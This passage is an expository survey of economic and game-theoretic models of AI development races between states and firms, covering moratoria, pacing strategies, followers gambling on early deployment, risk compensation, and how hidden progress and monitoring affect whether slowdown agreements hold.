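Time matters even more because their "pause" is not quite a stop. In the formulas it is a safety level of 1, and a state that chooses it can still win. When both pause, one of them still collects the winner's payoff. This is closer to development under full precautions than to a halt. If the leader really stopped and the follower was certain to overtake it, Subversion would disappear from the example. The leader would face the follower's 15% risk whether or not it paused, and by pausing it would give up 0.81, the value of its chance of a safe win, so it would race at any value of *C*.

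How soon a follower would overtake depends partly on how much it copies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader with a six-month lead over a rival that gets 81% of its initial progress from techniques spreading out of the leader's programme. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, the risk of disaster is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. When the leader pauses alone, it learns how to make its systems safer while it waits and then finishes first.

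Gan's follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, so these figures don't measure provocation, but they show that slowing down can raise total risk without it. One rule caps the leader's monthly risk, and another makes the leader do its research with an older AI model. Both make the leader's own programme safer but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up when both systems are already powerful.

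Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state succeeds. A losing state might still finish its own unsafe system, in which case the 2.7% in the example is too low. The risk in Gan's model depends heavily on this assumption. If the danger ends when the first country succeeds, for instance because the winner can defend against the loser's system, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk. If both programmes run to completion, the risk is 79%.

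Repeated decisions can make restraint easier to sustain. In a dynamic version by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns on their ordinary AI work until it does. Suppose the countries fix their strategies at the start, *c* is 10, and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI. Accelerating against a baseline rival is worth an extra 10 when AGI arrives, but the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first. If careful development earns at least 1.2 more per round than accelerating, both countries can keep developing carefully.

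Countries that can react to each other have a further deterrent, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can end a slowdown, cheating is more attractive when rivals take longer to see new capabilities.

### Middle options, doubt and more players

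States can also do something between pausing and racing, such as continuing with more safety work. Roussel and colleagues expect a "Goldilocks-zone" in which this would be the rational choice. Their formulas give this result for a follower with *C* at 4.5, just high enough for it to pause when the leader pauses. If it also has a third option with a safety level of 0.95, that option gives it a 7.6% chance of winning and is worth 0.055 to it, compared with 0.047 for pausing and 0.032 for racing. It would therefore choose the middle option over a full pause, though the risk of disaster would be only 0.4%. If it could choose any safety level, it would pause completely only when *C* was above about 8.5.

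The states may also not know the capability gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about it would make a moratorium stable in more cases. The example is consistent with this. If the follower thinks gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, it pauses against a pausing leader once *C* reaches about 2.8, rather than the 3.9 needed for a known gap of 0.3. Its chance of winning now comes mostly from the case where the gap is small, and there it has a fair chance without cutting safety.

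The two states may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In the example, only the follower's view matters, because the leader pauses at any non-negative *C*. The leader could share all its evidence of danger, and the follower would still race unless that evidence raised the follower's estimate of *C* above 3.9.

Adding players could change the answer about provocation. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be rational less often with more players, but they don't model this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models *N* competing labs, each with a business to lose in a catastrophe and a chance at a prize for leadership. If one of several evenly matched labs slows slightly, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But with three or more labs, each starts with less than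 a one-half chance of winning, and an improvement in that chance also makes each month of extra speed add more to it, which favours speed.

When one of *N* labs slows down, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each lab already has, and they speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the existing business, and with four, more than eight times. Large cuts can have a different effect from small ones. In Gan's main example, three labs compete for a prize worth exactly three times their existing business, so the others don't respond to a slight slowdown. But when one lab almost stops its capability research, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

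## A follower that deploys before the technology is understood

Where safety comes from waiting, a follower can give it up by acting too early, before it has learned how the technology behaves.

### What patent races show about followers

Long before anyone modelled AI races, economists studied followers in patent races, where firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that is behind should keep going. In its first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and both firms lose money if both continue to the end. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The follower would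 still face a loss at that point and would have to quit. Since it can foresee this, it does better to quit at the start.

Even a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's drops out, because it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", where ε stands for an arbitrarily small head start.

A follower stays in the race if it has some way to leapfrog the leader. If research has two stages, the follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, which puts it ahead. It can also leapfrog if firms see each other's research effort only after a lag, because it can speed up and catch up before the leader responds. As the lag shrinks to zero, the smallest lead is again enough to make the follower quit. Seeing a rival's effort quickly therefore protects a leader that is ready to speed up in response. A leader that has publicly committed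 to a slow pace can't do this, so by the same reasoning its caution could bring back a follower that had given up.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about the technology. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

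A follower can also switch to a riskier method instead of working harder. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might let it catch up. As the outcome of that move becomes less variable, the result returns to ε-preemption, so the chance of an unusually good outcome is what keeps the follower in. In a related 2007 model by Anderson and Cabral, competitors' choices affect how variable their positions are. None of these models includes a disaster that harms both sides.

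### Three levels of knowledge

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower's gamble can also harm its rival. Two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and the same fixed chance of moving up one level in every period. At the start of each period, both states see both levels, then simultaneously choose whether to deploy or wait.

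A state can wait, deploy the strongest version it can build or, at level 2, deploy the weaker level-1 version. Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk of disaster or failure.

The risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. The level-1 version is equally powerful whichever state deploys it, but much more dangerous when a level-1 state does. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. The other gets its chance only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally powerful, each state is equally likely to go first.

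To be safer, a state must therefore either wait or deploy the weaker version. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues with one subtracted from each, so *e* still represents enmity.

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each state's choice depends only on the current knowledge levels and is a best response in every situation that could arise. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest total risk of disaster.

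### Why a capable follower gambles

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. In one of the settings Stafford and colleagues use, each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. The strongest version a state can build has an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, and a version one level weaker has a 1% risk. Suppose also that a follower that deploys its strongest version now has a 3% chance of winning, which leaves an 86% chance that the attempt fails harmlessly.

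A follower with high enmity can gain by deploying even when the attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster (11%) as to win (3%). At an enmity of 0.9, winning is 0.9 better for the follower than losing, while a disaster is only 0.1 worse. If it would otherwise be certain to lose, the attempt has an expected gain of 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and an expected loss of 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected gain is only 0.015 and the expected loss is 0.055, so the follower waits. It also waits at high enmity if its technology is too weak to give it a real chance of winning. With a 0.5% chance at an enmity of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.0045, which is less than the expected loss of 0.011.

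The table gives the total risk over the race, calculated from the model's rules. In every row, the leader deploys the weaker version, and if the follower catches up, both states deploy it.

| Enmity | Follower's chance of winning per attempt | Follower's choice | Total risk while the follower is behind | Total risk once it has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Waits | 8.1% | 8.1% |
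| 0.9 | 3% | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

In the last row, catching up makes the race much safer. At level 2, the former follower can deploy the level-1 version with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, and its chance of winning per attempt rises from 3% to 13%, so it no longer needs the dangerous gamble. In the first two rows, the follower was not gambling before it caught up, so catching up adds a second state that deploys and raises the total risk very slightly.

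Here, a state that has caught up has a fairly safe way to compete, and the most reckless state is the one a step behind with a technology that might just work. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two racers, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. In the patent races, by contrast, firms try hardest when they are close, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow gap makes the winner less safe.

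### What happens if the leader commits to waiting

The states in this model never see each other's current choices, but the same rules can show what would happen if the leader publicly committed to waiting. In the last row of the table, the leader keeps deploying the weaker version and the follower, facing likely defeat, gambles. Suppose the leader instead commits to waiting until it has mastered the technology or the follower has caught up.

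The follower now has about an even chance of catching up before the leader reaches level 3. Because it is no longer nearly certain to lose, deploying early isn't worth an 11% risk of disaster, and the follower waits too. The total risk falls from 41% to 3.4%, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 48% to 73%. The leader's caution does not backfire in any of the three senses.

In this example, the leader's caution encourages the follower to be cautious too, but only if the follower knows about it. If the leader waited in secret and the follower kept taking risks because it expected the leader to deploy, the total risk would be about 70%. That is higher than in the ordinary race, where the leader's safer attempts often end the contest before the follower's dangerous ones do harm.

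The commitment also has to be binding, because once the follower is waiting, the leader could raise its expected payoff from −0.24 to −0.22 by deploying the weaker version for one period. Some followers would gamble on deploying even if the leader were certain to wait. This happens when enmity is very close to 1 and the level-1 version is slightly more effective.

### When safer technology raises total risk

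Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the added risk can outweigh the safety improvement that causes it.

They illustrate this with a race at low enmity (*e* = 0.3), again with the leader at level 2 and the follower at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up. The level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time and the level-2 version 5% of the time. Deploying a version one level below a state's knowledge carries a fixed 5% risk, while the risk of deploying the strongest version the state can build varies.

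When that second risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy the strongest version they can. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits. Above about 20%, there is an even safer equilibrium in which the leader also waits, and the states deploy the weaker version if they become tied. The table gives the total risk for one value in each range.

| Risk of the strongest version, per attempt | Leader | Follower | Both, once tied | Total risk |
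|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Deploys strongest version | Deploys | Deploy strongest version | 16% |
| 18% | Deploys weaker version | Waits | Deploy strongest version | 9.4% |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy weaker version | 3.7% |

Research that cut the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 15% would more than quadruple the total risk. Further cuts would lower the total, because the states would already be making their most dangerous choices. But even if the strongest version's risk fell almost to 5%, the total would still be about 5.3%, more than at the start.

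In the first row, the leader's recklessness is partly a response to the follower's. The leader would do better with the weaker version if the follower were certain to wait, but because the follower will deploy, the leader uses its strongest version to get the first chance, hoping to end the race before the follower can cause a disaster.

Expectations can produce the same result on their own. When the risk of the strongest version is 18%, the model also has an equilibrium in which both states deploy the strongest version they can, with a total risk of about 19%. The leader does so because it expects the follower to deploy, and the follower deploys because it expects to lose otherwise. Stafford and colleagues report only the safer equilibrium, so their figures assume that the states coordinate on restraint even though neither can see the other's restraint.

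The more hostile rivals are, the more likely safety improvements are to reduce total risk, because bitter rivals are already willing to use dangerous versions of the technology. The danger of risk compensation is greatest between rivals that have been holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of major military powers that have not fielded fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough to field.

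A cautious leader that shares its safety methods may make its rivals' systems safer, but it may also lead those rivals to deploy systems they would otherwise have kept back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back their results until they can make powerful versions of the technology much safer. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states have more reason to choose it.

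### Deploying at a loss for fear of being second

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that must decide when to deploy AGI. More time spent on safety research raises π, the probability that the system is safe. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and a disaster costs each state *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

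First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − π)*D*

Both states suffer the same disaster, so the loss from it cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Being first is therefore better than being second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a state deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more by coming second.

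If *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and π is 0.8, the suicide region runs from a prize of 12.5 to one of 62.5. With a prize of 50, deploying first is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and coming second is worth −40. If *D* doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at a loss. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race at a loss for a similar reason, since staying out doesn't protect them from doom.

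The cancellation depends on two assumptions about the rival. One is that it will deploy now if this state doesn't. Tan treats a rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. Suppose instead that the rival certainly won't deploy for a year, and that another year of research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.88. With a prize of 50, waiting a year and then deploying first is worth 44 − 24 − 10 = 10 (ignoring any discount for the delay), compared with −10 for deploying now. The size of the disaster matters again because waiting makes a disaster less likely.

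Tan reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring, but by verbal argument rather than by solving the model again. If monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, a state can put safety first. If it shows that the rival is close to deploying, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. A leader that could deploy but has chosen to wait is less reassuring than one that can't deploy yet, because it may quickly change its mind. Announcing its decision to wait might calm the follower, but evidence of how close it is to deployment could have the opposite effect.

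The other assumption is that the two systems are equally safe. If they are not, the gain from being first is

π(own)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(own) − π(rival))

Tan applies this formula to states that believe they are safer than their rivals. This makes the last term positive, and Tan calls it a "saviour premium", an extra reason to deploy first. But the term is negative for a follower that knows its rival is safer. If the follower's system is 80% likely to be safe and the leader's is 95% likely, the last term is −30 when *D* is 200. The follower then prefers to be first only if the prize is worth more than 50, instead of 12.5. A worse disaster (a larger *D*) makes this follower more reluctant to go first, although it has no effect between equally safe rivals.

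Sharing the prize also weakens the fear of being second. With the original numbers, if the second state were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, there would be no reason to rush until the prize was worth at least 112.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states combined.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms have a reason to want to be second, because a firm can survive its rival's mistake and learn from it. As the earlier table showed, a firm in this model matches its rival's caution in one case and does the opposite in the other.

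In the same example, the shared design has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and the liability is three times one period's monopoly profit. With perfect tests, the firms learn nothing extra from releasing early. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (0.7 − 0.9), while two firms that release together expect to lose 0.1 each. The only benefit of releasing early is a larger share of the market later.

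If a firm that releases early keeps more than about 79% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If it keeps less than about 64%, each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Between these values, each firm does best to match the other. A firm that sees its rival waiting therefore waits too, unless releasing early would let it keep more than about 79% of the market.

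Weaker tests can reverse this, because a waiting firm then learns more from its rival's release than from its own tests. When an early firm keeps 60% of the market and the tests catch fewer than about 84% of unsafe systems, a firm releases early if its rival waits. If the tests catch more, both firms wait.

The firm in this case rushes because it wants to find out whether the design is safe, not because it fears coming second. A visibly cautious rival would remove this reason to rush if it also published better tests.

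The reversal depends on the firms' systems being alike. Choi and colleagues also examine cases in which a firm learns more from its own tests than it would from a rival's failure. When they set the liability equal to one period's profit and weight the two periods equally, any firm in these cases that would release early against a waiting rival would also release early against a rival that didn't wait, so the rival's caution doesn't provoke the release. A firm may still have a reason to let the other go first, even if their systems have nothing in common. If most systems are unsafe, the early firm will probably have to withdraw, leaving the market to the firm that waited.

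A follower can also learn from a rival's release only if the damage is limited. Choi and colleagues note that what a single firm learns from early release has no value if it can't withdraw the technology. After a disaster of the kind Tan describes, the second side would be no better able to use the lesson. For systems that dangerous, the fact that nobody else has tried them gives a follower little reason to rush, and the fear of being second becomes the more important motive.

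## A leader that slows to match safety progress while the follower catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress as it happens. They wrote it after AI executives and researchers called in 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", and they ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention. A leader that slows down in their model gives up its lead, but under some conditions this is still its most profitable choice, because the follower will slow down too once it catches up.

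### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment; otherwise there is no risk. The rate at which disaster strikes, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

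A leader on the threshold can keep the risk at zero by moving at speed *g*, which matches safety progress. Pausing above the threshold is not safe, because the hazard depends on how far existing systems are ahead of safety progress, whether or not anyone is still developing new ones.

Until a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β, and it discounts future profit at a rate *r*. In the example used below, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 1/2 and *r* is 3. A racing firm's own progress then makes its profit grow at a rate of 2, and a racing rival makes it shrink at a rate of 1. If both race, both firms' profits grow at a rate of 1. If both pace, the rate is 0.5.

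A unit of time can be any length. If it is ten years, the discount rate is 30% a year and a hazard of 0.7 is a risk of about 7% a year.

### When the leader lets the follower draw level

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to let it catch up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, pace if they are on it, and pause if they are a little above it.

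The follower's sprint adds no risk in this model, because only the frontier creates risk. It even makes the leader more willing to slow down, because the leader has a shorter wait before the follower joins it in being cautious.

Suppose a leader on the threshold is ahead by *G* and slows to speed *g*. The gap closes after *G*/(1 − *g*) units of time, and the two firms then pace together. Per unit of its current profit, this is worth

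1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) × exp(−6*G*)

to the leader in the example. The 0.4 is the value of pacing together, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). The 1/3 is what pacing would be worth if the follower raced forever and never drew level. If the leader races instead, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, it gets 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.370 when λ is 0.7. At that hazard, it slows down only if its lead is smaller than about 0.098.

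In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows to match safety progress loses its whole lead, however wide, and a wider lead means a longer wait before the follower joins in. A wide lead therefore discourages caution, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it lets the leader be cautious.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a follower needed four months at racing speed to reach the leader's current position, and the leader slowed to half that speed to match safety progress, the follower would catch up in eight months.

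Firms can also get too far ahead of safety to pause. With a constant hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.07 units of time, or eight months if a unit is ten years. If it would take longer, they keep racing forever, because a longer pause would reduce their growth while leaving them exposed to the risk.

### Three regimes

The hazard may rise as the frontier moves further ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

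| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a world where both firms race with one where both pace. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profit. If the hazard is below this amount, racing is worth more than pacing. A firm level with its rival can also secure the racing payoff on its own, since the worst its rival can do is race too. No arrangement to pace forever will therefore hold. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.4. Racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually, but the firms discount the future so heavily that they accept it.

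The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down won't reduce the rival's progress, so the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in exchange for a period without risk. This is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 1.

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profit.

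Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that would race forever after any departure from pacing. This harsher threat leaves the lower cutoff unchanged, so it doesn't make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards. If α exceeds the sum of the discount rate and a constant hazard (it doesn't in the example), and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, threats and promises also support a more dangerous equilibrium, in which one firm races while the other waits, and they take turns. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they risk disaster. A firm that visibly pauses in this equilibrium is inviting its rival to take a risk, and it expects the rival to pause for it in turn.

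### Slowing down against a rival that never will

One of the paper's examples shows how much expectations matter in the middle range. The leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, giving an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader slows to match safety progress, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time.

During the slowdown, the effects of the leader's and follower's progress on the leader's profit cancel out, so that profit stays constant. Its discounted value over this period is (1 − exp(−0.6))/3, or 0.150. The delay discounts whatever comes afterwards to 0.549 of its value. If the rival keeps racing, the leader does best to race again too, which is worth 0.3448 before that discount. The slowdown is then worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at the start.

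If the rival paces once it catches up, the continuation is worth 0.4 and the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. The table also shows the chance of disaster within one unit of time, calculated from the example's hazard.

| What happens | Value to the leader | Leader keeps its lead? | Chance of disaster within one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader races from the start | 0.3448 | Yes | 80% |
| Leader slows, rival keeps racing once level | 0.3396 | No | 64% |
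| Leader slows, rival paces once level | 0.3699 | No | 0 |

The leader loses its lead in both slowdowns, but it loses safety only if the rival keeps racing. Even in that case, slowing down postpones the danger, so the middle row is safer than the top one. The leader rejects that slowdown because it would lose 0.0052 in profit. It would expect to gain from slowing down if it thought there was more than about a 17% chance that the rival would pace after catching up.

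This is not backfire in any of the three senses. The follower races whenever it is behind, regardless of what the leader does, so it would also catch up with a leader that slowed in secret. But whereas firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model slow down once they believe a rival's commitment, Fudenberg and Koh's follower does not slow down in return until it has caught up, and the leader loses its lead in the meantime.

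A leader that slows down can at least speed up again at any time, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which can never restart once they stop.

### Progress that rivals can't see yet

AI companies often have internal systems that outsiders don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model with a lag, *L*, between developing a system and deploying it. Rivals see the system only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn profit and create risk.

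Suppose both firms have been pacing and one begins to race in secret. For *L* units of time, its rival doesn't notice and keeps pacing. When the first unexpectedly powerful system comes out, the cheat is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap.

With a constant hazard of 0.7 and the other numbers as before, racing in secret is worth

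0.4545 − 0.0842 × exp(−2.2*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.370, the same as an open race, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 0.4545, the value of racing against a rival that paces forever. The two options are equal when exp(−2.2*L*) is 0.648, at a lag of about 0.197, so pacing can be sustained only if the lag is no longer than that.

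The next table repeats the calculation for other constant hazards and gives the largest lead that a leader on the threshold would give up when there is no lag.

| Hazard | Largest lead the leader would give up | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.098 | 0.197 |
| 0.8 | 0.172 | 0.349 |
| 0.9 | 0.293 | 0.609 |
| 1 | Any | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, secrecy stops mattering. Racing isn't worth the risk even against a rival that would never find out.

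If a unit of time is ten years, the longest tolerable lag, 0.197, is about two years, much longer than most companies would hold back a finished model. But on that scale, a racing firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of only 20% a year. If a unit is one year, everything happens ten times as fast, and the longest tolerable lag is about ten weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. This disclosure mainly exposes a lack of caution. A firm can risk slowing to match safety progress if it will quickly see when its rival stops doing the same.

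In Gan's model of competing labs, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the risk from all of them. In his main example, the share of computing power that labs put into capability research would fall from 50% to 0.06%. He acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, which brings back part of the race.

The tolerable lag may also shrink over time. It is constant in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's top speed never changes. In Gan's model of two countries, computing power keeps growing while both pause, so the time the follower needs to reach a halted leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 if it secretly restarts after two years of pausing. The longer the pause, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

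More monitoring can make up for this, but it adds costs. Gan assigns invented payoffs of 2.5 to a country when both keep the agreement, 3.2 when it cheats successfully, and 1 when it is caught and the race resumes. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating falls to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). As the available time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more and more monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, the countries would stop agreeing to fund it after month 18.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start.

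### If the follower is dangerous before it catches up

The pacing strategy works only if the follower can rush to catch up without causing harm. That is plausible if danger comes only from capabilities nobody has had before, but less so if a system can cause a disaster because its developer was careless.

In Gan's two-country model, each side's system carries its own risk, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed. The table shows what happens when the leader slows down by putting a smaller share of its computing power into capability research while the follower races. The figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

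| Leader's research share | Risk of disaster from the leader | Risk from the follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.85% | 13% | 59% | 72% |

A moderate slowdown lowers the total by 23 percentage points. A drastic slowdown makes the leader much safer still, but it prolongs the race enough for the follower to reach dangerous capabilities, which removes most of the benefit.

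The leader stays ahead in all three rows. Against Fudenberg and Koh's follower, a pacing leader is bound to lose its lead, because that follower can always match a racing leader's speed. Gan's follower can't overtake the leader by copying it, and its own research runs at only about 13% of a racing leader's pace at the same capability and date. Whether a pacing leader keeps its lead therefore depends on how well the follower can advance alone. A 0.85% share is about the smallest that keeps the lead, and it leaves the leader almost no time to respond if anything changes.

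### If firms can affect safety

Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold moves at the same rate whatever the firms do, and it protects both equally. A leader that slows down is therefore waiting for safety progress without contributing to it, and the follower doesn't need to do any safety work of its own.

In Gan's two-country model, if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research but both programmes run to completion, the risk of disaster is 94%. The risk falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader's ordinary programme does, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A cautious leader may therefore reduce risk more by sharing its findings than by setting an example, though such sharing can't be assumed.

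In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.65 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.7, so racing would stop being an equilibrium at any constant hazard between 0.7 and 1. A leader that sped up safety research for everyone would do more to slow its rival than one that only waited. But if the hazard rises gently enough from zero, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

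Gan's labs respond in the opposite way. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change speed, the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation between states.

The two models reach different results because safety progress has a different effect in each. In one, a faster threshold lets a careful firm move faster, so it gives up less by being cautious. In Gan's, more productive safety research makes the racing labs safer at their existing speed, so they gain less from caution because a month's delay removes less danger. Real safety research probably has both effects to some degree.

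### More than two firms

One racing firm is enough to push the frontier above the threshold, so pacing requires every firm to hold back. In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the industry gets only 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all three to the same pace would bring. In the main version of the model, each lab also races harder when there are more labs. Labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

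His labs choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, which rules out the kind of response that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms can respond to each other, extra firms could help sustain pacing. Suppose a third firm reduced each rival's profit as much as the second does. In the running example, a race among all three would then leave no firm's profit growing (2 − 1 − 1 = 0). The threat of such a race could sustain pacing at any positive hazard, provided every firm could see the others and believed the threat. If the damage from rivals were instead spread more thinly as firms joined, the cutoffs wouldn't change. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a third firm, so this is only an extension of their formulas.

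### If a disaster costs more than profits

If a disaster would hit both firms, each has a stake in the other's caution. But once the leader is above the threshold, the follower's own caution is pointless because, as in Tan's cancellation effect, it wouldn't spare the follower the disaster. Caution would still protect the follower if a disaster hit only the firm that caused it.

Firms in the model also consider only their own lost profits when they weigh a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of the wider losses into account. With a constant hazard, a firm that regards a disaster as *k* times as bad as losing its future profits behaves as if the hazard were *k* times as high. At a hazard of 0.3, firms that care only about profit race. If both firms thought a disaster twice as bad as losing their future profits, they would act as if the hazard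 were 0.6, and pacing would become possible. If they thought it four times as bad, they would act as if the hazard were 1.2, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

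## Doubt about a rival's progress and about whether it will stop

In the pacing model, a firm that slows down can speed up again, and it knows that its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's slightly earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The paper later also drops the assumption that each firm knows its rival wants to avoid a disaster.

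### How far the race goes when every stop is visible

In this model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, as if disaster lay at some unknown point ahead. Until both firms stop, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profit at the level they have reached.

Continuing AI development for another moment raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. Continuing looks worthwhile as long as that percentage exceeds the probability of the loss. A firm that continues takes market share from a rival that is about to stop but not from one that will keep pace, so expecting a rival to stop soon is a reason to continue.

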